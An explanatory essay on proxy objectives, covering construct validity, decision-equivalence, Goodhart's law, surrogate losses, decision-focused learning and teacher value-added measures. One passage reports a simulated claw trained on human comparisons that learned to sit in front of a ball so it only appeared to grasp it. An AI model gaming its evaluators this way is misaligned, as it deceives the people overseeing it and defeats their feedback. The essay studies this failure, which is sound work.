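# Why proxy objectives are needed when goals such as justice or education quality are hard to measure

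## Idealised goals, proxies, and what it means for a proxy to be good enough

A proxy objective, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of a goal that is hard to measure. A government that wants its citizens to live well tracks gross domestic product, a person who wants to be healthy counts steps, and a school district that wants good teaching collects test scores. The idealised goal is what the person or institution really wants, whether or not anyone can measure it.

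People used proxies long before computers existed, but machine learning makes them harder to avoid. Programmers in this branch of AI do not write out rules for every case. They let a program adjust itself to data until some score improves, so they need a target they can measure. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, writes in his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* that many of the goals people care about are hard to measure or even define. Some are too abstract, such as justice, freedom and equity, while others are hard to observe directly, such as the quality of education in schools. Designers therefore substitute an approximate goal that they can measure and that seems likely to correlate with the original one.

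A proxy of this kind always leaves something out. But Hendrycks adds that designers can neglect the differences between a proxy and its goal when those differences don't change the system's decisions. Without that qualification, the argument would rule out every proxy, since none matches its goal in full. Imperfection alone is therefore little reason to reject a proxy unless it changes what anybody does.

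*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. A robot can fail because it learned badly from a sensible formula, but this section is about a separate problem, the gap between the ideal and design specifications, which can cause harm even when the robot learns perfectly.

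### Why a goal may have no number

"Hard to measure" covers at least four different troubles, and they don't all yield to the same remedy.

People may disagree about what the goal means. Two flatmates may both want to split the housework fairly, but one thinks this means equal hours and the other thinks whoever has the shorter working week should do more. Even if they timed every chore and accepted each other's logs, they could still disagree about whether the split was fair. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such an idea essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in several ways, which vary with context and sometimes conflict. They argue that many disputes over the right formula for fairness are really about what fairness is, and therefore about values, and that people should have these disputes openly instead of leaving them "couched indirectly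 in mathematics". Psychologists have had the same problem with more ordinary ideas. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others and a colleague who also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the researcher that it doesn't.

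People can also agree on a goal that is latent, meaning that it can't be observed directly and has to be inferred. A parent who wonders whether a child is good at mathematics has a clear enough idea of what that means, but has to infer the ability from homework, marks and how fast the child works out the change in a shop.

Some goals can be observed directly, but too late to guide decisions. Someone who plants an apple tree wants apples, but in the first summer can inspect only the leaves. Public programmes often have this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) studies automated decision systems, which predict something about a person to help an official decide. It distinguishes the short-term outcomes an organisation can measure from the medium- and long-term outcomes and policy goals the programme is meant to achieve,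 such as better health across a population.

Proxies are also needed because measuring a goal directly can cost too much. The buyer of a used car could pay a mechanic to take the engine apart, but on a cheap car the bill might exceed the price, so the buyer reads the mileage instead. Hendrycks describes a similar constraint in a laboratory, where researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by showing human evaluators pairs of video clips and asking which looked closer to a grasp. The claw ended up in front of the ball, where it only appeared to be holding it. Another camera angle or more time per clip might have exposed the error, but no one can afford unlimited sensors and evaluators.

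Money can remove the obstacle of cost, and waiting can remove delay, though the decision often can't wait. Neither resolves a disagreement like the flatmates' about what the goal is. For a latent goal, more money buys more indicators, but someone still has to argue from the indicators to the goal itself. School quality has all four problems, since people dispute what schools are for, ability is latent, the benefits for adult life arrive decades later, and nobody can pay to have every lesson observed. Measuring it therefore takes more than better instruments, although the phrase "difficult to observe" might suggest that they would be enough.

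### Constructs and the evidence that a measure fits them

The most developed tools for latent goals come from psychology. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and their examples include cheerfulness and the ability to plan experiments. Social scientists use the word more broadly, for any theoretical property they infer from observations. Operationalising a construct means choosing a procedure that turns it into numbers.

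Jacobs and Wallach use the simple example of socioeconomic status, by which they mean a person's social and economic position in relation to others. The easiest way to operationalise it is to use income. Measuring status by recorded income assumes that status equals true income and that recorded income equals true income. Both assumptions can fail. A wealthy artist who earns very little has a higher status than their income suggests. Recorded income can also be wrong, even though income is among the most observable social facts. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system counted a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period that started with the claim. Someone who received a £1,000 monthly wage on 30 March and the next one on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and could lose benefit as a result.

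Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to capture. If an accepted yardstick existed, we could easily check a measure by correlating it with the yardstick. Cronbach and Meehl wrote for cases where no yardstick is fully adequate. Their method is to work out what else should be true if the measure worked, and then check whether it is.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate construct validity with an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and that they fall in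 a sensible order across diagnosed groups of patients. Scores show almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation. No single correlation is enough to support the claim about anxiety. The support comes from a web of expected relations, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, and from the fact that the observations could have contradicted it.

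The result is a matter of degree. In another invented example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which the investigator has defined as irrelevant to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the test's reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that seems to require creativity, which suggests, tentatively, that at least 36 per cent of the variation is relevant. On these figures, the relevant share lies somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent.

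A proxy can become more reliable than the standard people first checked it against. The idea of temperature began with objects that felt hot or cold, and early users trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, gave regular results for melting points and gas pressure, and eventually got a physical theory to explain why they worked. People now trust a thermometer over their own sense of touch when the two disagree. Cronbach and Meehl call this process lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. It is the best hope for any proxy, but it depended on many regularities and a theory to explain them, and the idea of justice has nothing comparable.

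Jacobs and Wallach brought this tradition to computer science. They ask that a measure be reliable, which means roughly that it gives the same result twice when nothing has changed, and that it be valid in seven respects. Income as a measure of socioeconomic status does well in some of these respects and badly in others.

| Aspect of validity | What it asks | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
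| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes: a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure include everything relevant and nothing else? | No: it omits wealth, education and occupation |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures of the same thing? | Partly: broader measures would differ from it |
| Discriminant | Does it track some other construct more closely than it should? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning |
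| Predictive | Does it forecast related facts that are not built into it? | Somewhat, mainly for the rich and the poor |
| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers have good reason to expect? | Mostly, though rich students with low incomes break the link with health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A benefits office that misreads income can refuse people in need |

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the list to language models that judge other models' text. But plenty of measurement work still skips such checks. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines studies that convert each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and treat the distance between two embeddings as the "novelty" of one document relative to the other. A large distance may reflect a new idea, but it may equally reflect a change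 of vocabulary or subfield. The paper calls this habit "measurement by renaming", meaning that researchers name a convenient quantity after the construct without showing that it measures the construct.

### How a proxy can differ from its goal

Validity describes how well a measure fits the goal, but it also helps to know how the measure departs from it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, usefully divides these departures into kinds. It represents the goal as a function of many features of the world, which Neth calls true utility. Suppose, for illustration, that a school's quality is its safety score plus three times its learning score, with both scores running from 0 to 10.

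A subset proxy leaves out some of the features. Someone who looks only at learning will prefer a school that scores 9 for learning and 2 for safety to one that scores 8 and 9, although the full formula gives the first school 29 and the second 33. Neth concentrates on this kind of proxy because it arises naturally when people count the features they can measure and drop the rest.

Another kind of proxy keeps all the features but uses a simpler formula. If nobody knows how much more learning matters than safety, an inspector may just add the two scores. A school with 5 for learning and 8 for safety then gets 13 and ranks above a school with 9 and 2, which gets 11. If the proper formula counts learning three times as much as safety, the schools get 23 and 29, and the order reverses. The inspector already has all the features, so collecting more would not help.

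A correlated proxy shares no features with the goal. For example, good schools may attract more applicants, but the number of applications per place is not part of a school's quality on this definition. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score predicts something the employer does care about. Such proxies can work very well, but they depend entirely on the correlation, and a school can raise its applications by advertising without improving.

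Real measures do not always fit neatly into one category, because the classification depends on how the goal is defined, and that definition may be disputed. Someone who thinks tested knowledge is one part of education may count a test score as a subset proxy, while someone who thinks such knowledge is only a symptom of education may count the same score as a correlated proxy.

### Decision-equivalence

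A proxy is decision-equivalent to a goal when choosing by either one leads to the same option among those actually available. This definition makes Hendrycks's remark about negligible differences precise. Decision-equivalence has little to do with how accurately the proxy measures the goal, as an invented example shows.

Suppose parents want to choose the best of three schools. School A has a true quality of 70, School B 60 and School C 50. The parents cannot see these figures, so they must rely on a test.

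| | School A | School B | School C | Choice | Average error | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | 50 | A | – | – |
| Reading test | 88 | 80 | 71 | A | 19.7 | 0 |
| Science test | 88 | 90 | 71 | B | 23.0 | 10 |
| Inspection score | 65 | 66 | 50 | B | 3.7 | 10 |

The reading test is wrong by about 20 points for every school, but parents who rely on it still choose the best one. The science test differs from the reading test in only one score, yet that difference leads parents to choose School B, which is a worse school. The inspection score is by far the most accurate, with an average error under 4 points, but it also leads them to School B. High correlation with true quality doesn't guarantee a good choice either, since the science test and the inspection score both correlate with it at more than 0.8.

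Whether a measure ranks two schools correctly depends on how its errors differ between them. Suppose School A is truly 10 points better than School B. A measure will rank B first only if it overstates B by more than 10 points relative to A. The reading test overstates A by 18 points and B by 20, a difference of 2, so A still ranks first. The science test overstates A by 18 and B by 30, a difference of 12, so B ranks first. The inspection score also ranks B first, even though its errors are small, because it understates A by 5 and overstates B by 6, a difference of 11.

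The last column of the table shows what Neth calls ideal proxy loss, which is the value lost, measured by the goal itself, when someone takes the option that is best by the proxy instead of the one that is best by the goal. It also gives a rough estimate of how much a better measure is worth. Neth compares this loss with the cost of finding and pursuing the true goal. If a thorough investigation of the three schools would cost the parents the equivalent of 4 points of quality, it would be worth paying for if the alternative is the science test, but not if the alternative is the reading test.

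A proxy that is decision-equivalent to the goal for one decision may not be for another. An authority that wants to find the weakest school can use any of the three measures, because all of them put School C last. But suppose the authority gives an award to every school with a true quality of at least 65. Only School A should receive one, but all three schools score at least 65 on the reading test. Sharing out a budget in proportion to quality is more demanding still. If the budget is £180,000, School A should receive £70,000 but would receive about £66,300 based on the reading test, even though the test ranks the schools correctly.

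Whether a proxy is good enough depends just as much on the available options. A fourth school, D, spends its afternoons on practice papers, has a true quality of 55 and scores 92 on the reading test. If D is added to the options, the parents choose it and lose 15 points of true quality, even though the test and the other three schools have not changed.

We can fill in the top row of the table only because the example is invented, and anyone who could see those values would not need a test. In practice, people can judge a test by investigating a few schools thoroughly and comparing, by waiting for long-run results, or by building a case from the kinds of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl describe. Such evidence usually concerns how a measure behaves across a whole population, but choosing the best option depends on the few candidates near the top. A generally valid measure may still put two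 of them in the wrong order if they are close. When the candidates are far apart, a crude measure is often good enough.

### Goodhart's law

School D raises a further difficulty, since schools notice what parents base their choices on. According to Goodhart's law, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (Goodhart, 2006). A measure that tracked a goal may therefore stop tracking it once people start using the measure to make decisions.

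The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed it in "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. He was discussing monetary targets, and according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he called the line a throwaway remark. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is stronger than the original. Hendrycks objects that it makes failure sound all-or-nothing, when some proxies withstand far more optimisation pressure than others. By optimisation pressure he means the total effort put into raising the proxy, which grows with the incentives, the ability of whoever is raising it, and the time available.

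His standard illustration is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial administration paid a bounty for dead rats and accepted a tail as proof. Some people cut off the tails and let the rats go, and others bred rats for their tails. Before the bounty, a severed tail would have been decent evidence of a dead rat. The payment gave people a reason to find new ways to produce tails, much as competition for pupils gives schools a reason to become like School D.

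## Classification: what a learning system needs from its target

Classification means sorting cases into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. The share of emails that a filter sorts correctly is much easier to define than justice or good teaching, and anyone with a set of labelled emails can calculate it. Designers still usually train the filter on a different number, as a proxy for that share, because of the way learning systems improve.

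### How a model learns from a number

Suppose a company has 10,000 emails that its staff have marked as spam or legitimate. The mark is the target variable, or label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. The model here is a formula that scores each email by adding up a weight for each word in it, and a high score means spam. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are useless.

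In each round of training, the computer scores a different batch of emails. A loss function compares each score with its label and produces a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The computer averages these numbers and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the average. After thousands of rounds, the designers test the filter on emails they kept out of training.

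Most machine learning fits this pattern. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) describe it as a search through a set of possible models for the one with the lowest value of some objective, often with a penalty for complicated models. The objective may be a prediction error or, with the sign reversed, a reward. Anything the designers want but leave out of the objective has no direct influence on the search.

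The procedure needs a number for every training example, which can be hard to get. A phone company that offers discounts to keep its customers wants to know whom a discount would persuade to stay. But each customer either gets the discount or doesn't, so the company never observes the difference it makes to any one person. Many firms instead predict something they can record, such as who will leave. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that the customers most likely to leave aren't necessarily the ones a discount would keep. But they argue that such a proxy target can lead to decisions at least as good as those from a model of the discount's effect, partly because firms have far more data on the proxy.

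The procedure also needs many examples, so each one must be easy to obtain. An experienced inspector might judge 30 schools a year very well, but 30 judgements are too few to set thousands of weights. For a spam filter, staff can label the emails once and the computer can reuse the labels in every round. A system that writes text produces new text after each adjustment, and nobody can read all of it, so developers of AI assistants train a second model, called a reward model, to score it.

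Finally, the score has to change when the model gets slightly better. The share of correct answers fails on this point.

### Why accuracy itself needs a proxy

Suppose a filter gives one spam email a 0.40 probability of being spam. The filter treats anything below 0.50 as legitimate, so it makes an error. A small adjustment to the weights raises the probability to 0.45. The filter has improved, but the error count is still one.

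The logarithmic loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For this email it falls from 0.916 to 0.799, so the adjustment went in the right direction and the computer can continue that way. Almost every small adjustment leaves the error count unchanged, so that measure gives the computer no slope to follow.

A computer could in principle ignore slopes and look for the weights that make the fewest errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, note that this search is computationally intractable for many kinds of model. Rigollet (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, adds that it can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a more convenient function that stands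 in for the error count. They usually choose a convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. If the scores are weighted sums, as in the spam filter, the average loss is also bowl-shaped, so the computer can't get stuck in a hollow that isn't the lowest.

None of the earlier reasons for using a proxy (disagreement, latency, delay and cost) applies to classification. The designers know what they want and can measure it exactly, but they can't use that measure to guide the search for a classifier.

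Like any proxy, the logarithmic loss can rank options differently from the goal. Suppose one filter gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 on each of three emails. It makes no errors, and its average loss is 0.673. Another filter gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40. It makes one error, but its average loss is 0.312. A designer who chose the filter with the lower loss would get the less accurate one.

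### The guarantee for surrogate losses

There is nevertheless a good mathematical reason to trust the logarithmic loss. Imagine a large group of emails that look identical to the filter, of which a share p are spam. The filter has to give them all the same score s, and it will call them spam if s is positive. Written in terms of the score, the logarithmic loss is known as the logistic loss. It equals ln(1 + e^(−s)) for a spam email and ln(1 + e^s) for a legitimate one, so the expected loss for the group is

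p · ln(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^s).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives (1 − p) · e^s = p, so the loss is lowest at s = ln(p/(1 − p)). The best score is 1.39 if 80 per cent of the group are spam and −0.85 if 30 per cent are. It is positive exactly when more than half the emails are spam. Calling the group spam in exactly those cases is the most accurate decision possible with the same information, so minimising the surrogate leads to the same decisions as maximising accuracy.

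Bartlett and colleagues proved that this holds for a convex loss if and only if its slope at a score of zero is well defined and negative. The logistic loss meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2 there. The condition excludes some plausible losses, such as one Bartlett and colleagues construct that is convex and falls steadily as the score improves, but has a kink at zero. For a group in which 40 per cent of cases are positive, this loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither answer.

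The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues sets a ceiling on how much a model's error rate can exceed that of the best possible rule, given how far its expected surrogate loss is above the minimum. The ceiling falls to zero as that gap does, but it can fall slowly. Suppose every email has a 60 per cent chance of being spam, given the information the filter has. The best rule labels them all spam and is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A filter whose scores all fall just below zero labels them all legitimate and is wrong 60 per cent of the time. Its expected logistic loss is 0.693 against a minimum of 0.673, so a gap of only 0.02 in the loss corresponds to 20 percentage points of error. This is the worst case the theorem allows for a gap of that size. They also show that the ceiling is lower when few cases are close to even odds.

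These results assume that the set of possible models includes every measurable function of the inputs, and that the loss is averaged over the whole population instead of a sample. Real training satisfies neither assumption. Maier and colleagues list three resulting errors: the best available model may be too simple, the sample may differ from the population, and the algorithm may stop before it reaches the minimum. They conclude that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly. They are right, but the model's decisions can still be correct, because a filter can miss the minimum and still give every email a score with the correct sign.

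The guarantee also holds only relative to the labels. If staff mark newsletters that bore them as spam, the filter that is most accurate on those labels will hide such newsletters. Whether the labels capture what the company means by spam is a question of construct validity, which cannot be settled by choosing a different loss function.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even with perfect labels, accuracy is often the wrong goal because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that hiding a legitimate email, perhaps a job offer, does nine times as much harm as letting a spam email through. The filter should then hide an email only if the probability that it is spam is above 0.90. An email with a 0.80 probability of being spam has a positive score and counts as spam under the most accurate rule, but it should stay in the inbox.

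With the logistic loss, the ideal score determines the probability of spam, so the designer can simply raise the cut-off from zero to ln 9, or about 2.20. This doesn't work with the hinge loss, which is used in support vector machines. Its ideal score is +1 whenever an email is more likely than not to be spam and −1 whenever it is less likely, so emails with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 get the same score and no cut-off can separate them. Yet the hinge loss has the tighter guarantee for accuracy, since a gap of 0.02 in the loss allows at most 2 extra percentage points of error. A designer who knew only the guarantees would therefore choose the hinge loss, even though it is unsuitable when one kind of error is worse than the other.

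A model that is too simple for the facts can also lead to bad decisions. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a traveller choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, while the cost of the other depends on a feature such as the weather. The traveller forecasts that cost with a straight line, although the true relation is curved. With the line that fits the data best, the traveller switches routes when the feature reaches 4, but should switch at around 1. Another line fits the data much worse but puts the switch in the right place. A model that could follow the curve would allow both a good fit and a good decision.

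The same conflict can appear when a driver chooses between two routes. Suppose route A really takes 10 minutes and route B takes 11. One model forecasts 10.6 minutes for A and 10.5 for B. Its squared error, the usual loss for numerical forecasts, is 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. Another model forecasts 5 and 8 minutes, with a squared error of 5² + 3² = 34. A driver who follows the first model takes route B and loses a minute, while one who follows the second takes route A. The second model badly underestimates both times but ranks the routes correctly, as the reading test did with the schools.

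### Training for the decision

If forecasts matter only because of the choices they lead to, it seems natural to train on the quality of those choices, which researchers call decision-focused learning. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) defines a loss for this, called the SPO loss. For each training example, it is the true cost of the option that looks best on the forecasts minus the true cost of the best option, which is Neth's ideal proxy loss. In the route example, it is 1 minute for the accurate model and 0 for the inaccurate one.

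The decision loss has the same problem as the error count, which Elmachtoub and Grigas prove is a special case of it. If the forecast for route A improves from 10.6 to 10.55 minutes, the driver still takes route B and still loses a minute. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a convex surrogate, the SPO+ loss, which is never smaller than the decision loss. For these two routes, the SPO+ loss is 1 + 2 × (forecast for A − forecast for B), or zero if that is negative.

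| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 10.5 | 0.61 | B | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10.55 | 10.5 | 0.55 | B | 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8 | 34 | A | 0 | 0 |

The SPO+ loss falls from 1.2 to 1.1 while the driver's choice stays the same, just as the logarithmic loss falls while the error count stays the same. Training for the decision therefore still requires a proxy, though one much closer to the decision.

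Minimising the SPO+ loss also minimises the decision loss if the population is fully known, the model is unrestricted, the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average, and one option is best on average. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) adds bounds, much like those of Bartlett and colleagues, for models that only come close to the minimum. But under the same ideal conditions, minimising ordinary squared error also leads to the best decisions, because a driver who knows the expected time of every route can take the shortest. The case for decision-focused learning therefore depends on what happens when those conditions fail.

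Elmachtoub and Grigas tested this with simulated journeys across a grid of 40 road segments. They forecast the cost of each segment with a linear formula and varied how far the true relation was from linear. When the relation was linear or mildly curved, squared error did about as well as SPO+, and slightly better when the data were noisy. As the curvature increased, SPO+ generally did better. Liu's explanation is that the decision loss discards information about anything that doesn't affect the choice. This helps a model that is too simple to get everything right, because training concentrates on the cases where the choice is close, but it wastes useful information when the model could have learned the whole pattern.

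Forecasts trained this way can also be useless for any other purpose. In one of Elmachtoub and Grigas's examples, the lines that choose the right road for all 20 data points look nothing like the data. The forecasts of 5 and 8 minutes also send the driver down the right road, but a driver who had to arrive within 9 minutes would rely on them and be late.

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, but Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report a randomised trial with ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers have time to call only a few of them. The researchers assigned 9,000 participants to three equal groups. One group received no calls. In the other two, health workers called 300 women a week for six weeks, chosen with the help of a model that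 predicted how each woman's listening would change with and without a call. The researchers trained the model for one group to predict listening accurately, and trained the same kind of model for the other to maximise the listening that would result from calling the women it selected, as estimated from past records.

Without calls, participants lost a net total of 1,765 weeks of listening from where they began. Calls based on the accuracy-trained model reduced the loss by 10 per cent, and those based on the decision-trained model by 31 per cent. Because the number of calls was the same, the comparison isolates the choice of whom to call unusually well. But listening is itself a proxy for healthier behaviour, so Verma and colleagues ran a second study with 34,453 women. Interviewers asked about behaviour such as taking iron and calcium supplements, and they report statistically significant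 improvements. That study compared calls based on the decision-trained model with no calls, so it is stronger evidence for the calls than for this way of training the model.

Researchers are still working on how to train such models reliably. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, found that training directly on decisions is often unstable, because the loss is flat in some places and changes sharply in others. They use the ordinary prediction loss to guide the early adjustments, then reduce its influence. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still relies on the SPO+ surrogate for the same reason. The method also assumes that someone can record how well each option would have performed. A driver's log usually shows only the time on the road taken, and a goal such as justice has no agreed measure of performance to record.

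### How practitioners choose a target

The mathematics starts from a target label, but in practice someone has to choose it. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose their targets. Most of them started with whatever data they had and adjusted the target until it seemed good enough, rather than defining the construct, designing a measure and then collecting data, as a measurement textbook would recommend.

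The data scientists interviewed had five criteria for a target. They wanted it to be valid, to be something a model could predict well, to not demand too much time or money, to carry over to other schools or hospitals, and to be simple enough to explain and maintain. These criteria often conflicted. One participant thought that a model combining several outcomes gave a more valid measure of student engagement, but engineers and product managers distrusted it whenever it showed that their new features hadn't worked. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as hard data.

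In such conflicts, participants tended to sacrifice validity. They accepted an imperfect measure if the stakes seemed low, whereas several had fixed cut-offs for predictive performance. One dropped any project whose model scored below 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that performance is easier to enforce because it is a single number, while validity has to be judged from several kinds of evidence. The pressure described at the start of this section, that people find it easier to act on a number, therefore also affects the choice of target.

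One participant, for example, wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose a cardiovascular outcome as the target. That outcome proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function. Predictions improved, but the inputs included biomarkers closely related to the new outcome's definition, so the model may have been partly predicting its own inputs. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said that use in a clinic would call for more caution.

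The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, so it can't show how common these compromises are, but it does show that good predictive performance is weak evidence that a target is well chosen. Another participant built a model to find patients at risk of coeliac disease among everyone who visited a general clinic. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the records contained no results for the people the clinic most needed to find. The team couldn't detect this problem from the accuracy figure, because it came from the same records. They found no way round the problem and abandoned the project.

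## Education quality: test scores, teacher value-added and later life

A head teacher can't check whether a class of ten-year-olds has a good teacher as directly as a spam filter's designers can check whether an email is spam by reading it. Jackson (2016), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, describes a good teacher, at the broadest level, as one who teaches the skills pupils need to become productive adults. Many parents want more than that from a school, but even this fairly narrow goal still lies almost entirely in the future at the end of the school year, when the head teacher has to decide who will teach the next class.

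Waiting to see how pupils fare as adults is of limited use for judging their teachers. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), the best-known study of teachers' long-term effects, followed about a million American pupils into adulthood. The pupils were under 12 on average when the teachers taught them, and annual earnings only become a good guide to lifetime income in a person's late twenties. A judgment based on earnings would therefore come about 16 years after the teaching, when many of the teachers would have moved on or retired.

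Tax returns show what pupils go on to earn, but it is also hard to tell how much of that is due to any one teacher, because schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. Some parents ask for a particular teacher, and some teachers specialise in children who have fallen behind. Chetty and colleagues considered ranking teachers by their pupils' later earnings, but concluded that they couldn't do so without bias. A likely reason is that researchers can use a pupil's last test score to account for much of what will affect the next one, but a child has no earlier earnings they can use in the same way.

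### How value-added works

Test scores are available within the year and are correlated with later success. Chetty and colleagues found that pupils whose scores were one standard deviation higher earned 36 per cent more at age 28. One standard deviation here is roughly the gap between a middling pupil and one who outscores 84 per cent of the others. But the difference in earnings fell to 12 per cent among pupils with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, so much of it reflects earlier attainment and background. A district that ranked teachers by their classes' raw scores would often reward teachers just for having the strongest pupils.

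Value-added is an attempt to subtract what the pupils brought with them. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, define it as the average test-score gain of a teacher's pupils, adjusted for differences between classrooms in characteristics such as previous scores. The model behind it is

score = βX + μ + ε.

X is what the district knows about a pupil in advance, such as last year's scores, absences and whether the family is poor enough for free school meals. The weights β turn that information into a prediction. μ is the teacher's value-added, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as help from a grandparent or a cold on the day of the test.

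Suppose a district estimates from its records that a pupil usually scores 15 points plus 0.7 times last year's score, minus 3 points if the pupil gets free meals. A teacher with a class of four might have these results.

| Pupil | Last year's score | Free meals | Predicted score | Actual score | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | Yes | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Ben | 50 | No | 50 | 52 | +2 |
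| Carla | 60 | Yes | 54 | 53 | −1 |
| Dev | 70 | No | 64 | 70 | +6 |

The class averages 55, which is 3 points above its predicted average, and the district credits those 3 points to the teacher. A colleague's class averages 70 against a prediction of 71, so the colleague's value-added is −1 even though the pupils score much higher.

A single class is weak evidence, so researchers shrink the estimate towards zero, the average for all teachers. Suppose 40 per cent of the variance in teachers' yearly surpluses comes from lasting differences between teachers and 60 per cent from luck. The best forecast for our teacher is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points. If she averages 3 points over three years, the luck partly cancels out and its variance falls to a third, so the forecast rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) × 3 = 2 points.

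Chetty and colleagues shrink their estimates in this way. They also leave out the year whose pupils they are studying when they estimate a teacher's value-added. Otherwise, a teacher who got an unusually bright class in 1995 would have a high estimate because of that class, and the same pupils would go on to earn more even if the teacher had taught them nothing.

But shrinking only deals with luck. Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, separates a class's average surplus into the teacher's true effect, the hidden advantages of the pupils this teacher gets every year, the hidden advantages specific to this year's pupils, and noise such as "the proverbial dog barking on test day". More years of data reduce the influence of the last two, but don't correct for the kind of pupils a teacher gets every year. If a school always gives its hyperactive children to the same teacher,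 and the records don't show which children are hyperactive, her value-added will be too low however long the district collects data.

### Value-added and adult life

Critics of value-added also worry that some teachers may simply be good at preparing pupils for tests. Chetty and colleagues tested this by linking New York City school records to federal tax records. The school data covered grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14, from 1989 to 2009, and the tax data ran from 1996 to 2011. The linked sample contained 1.1 million pupils, and those who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches accounted for more than three-quarters of the observations.

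They compared pupils in two ways. First, they looked across classrooms to see whether pupils with high value-added teachers did better as adults than similar pupils with other teachers. This works only if the two groups don't also differ in ways missing from the records.

The second comparison relies on teachers changing jobs. If a fourth-grade teacher with high value-added leaves a school in 1995, the children who enter fourth grade that year will have worse teachers on average than the children a year ahead of them. The two groups attend the same school and probably come from similar families. If value-added matters for later life, a smaller share of the younger group should go to college.

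The table shows the main results of the comparison across classrooms. Each figure is the effect of spending one year in one subject with a teacher whose value-added is one standard deviation higher, which is the difference between a teacher at the middle of the distribution and one at the 84th percentile.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of the better teacher |
|---|---|---|
| In college at age 20 | 37.2% | +0.82 percentage points |
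| In a college whose former students earn more than the median | 13.4% | +0.72 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at age 28 | $21,256 | +$350, or 1.65% |

The comparison based on job changes gave almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points. It was too imprecise to provide a useful estimate of the effect on earnings.

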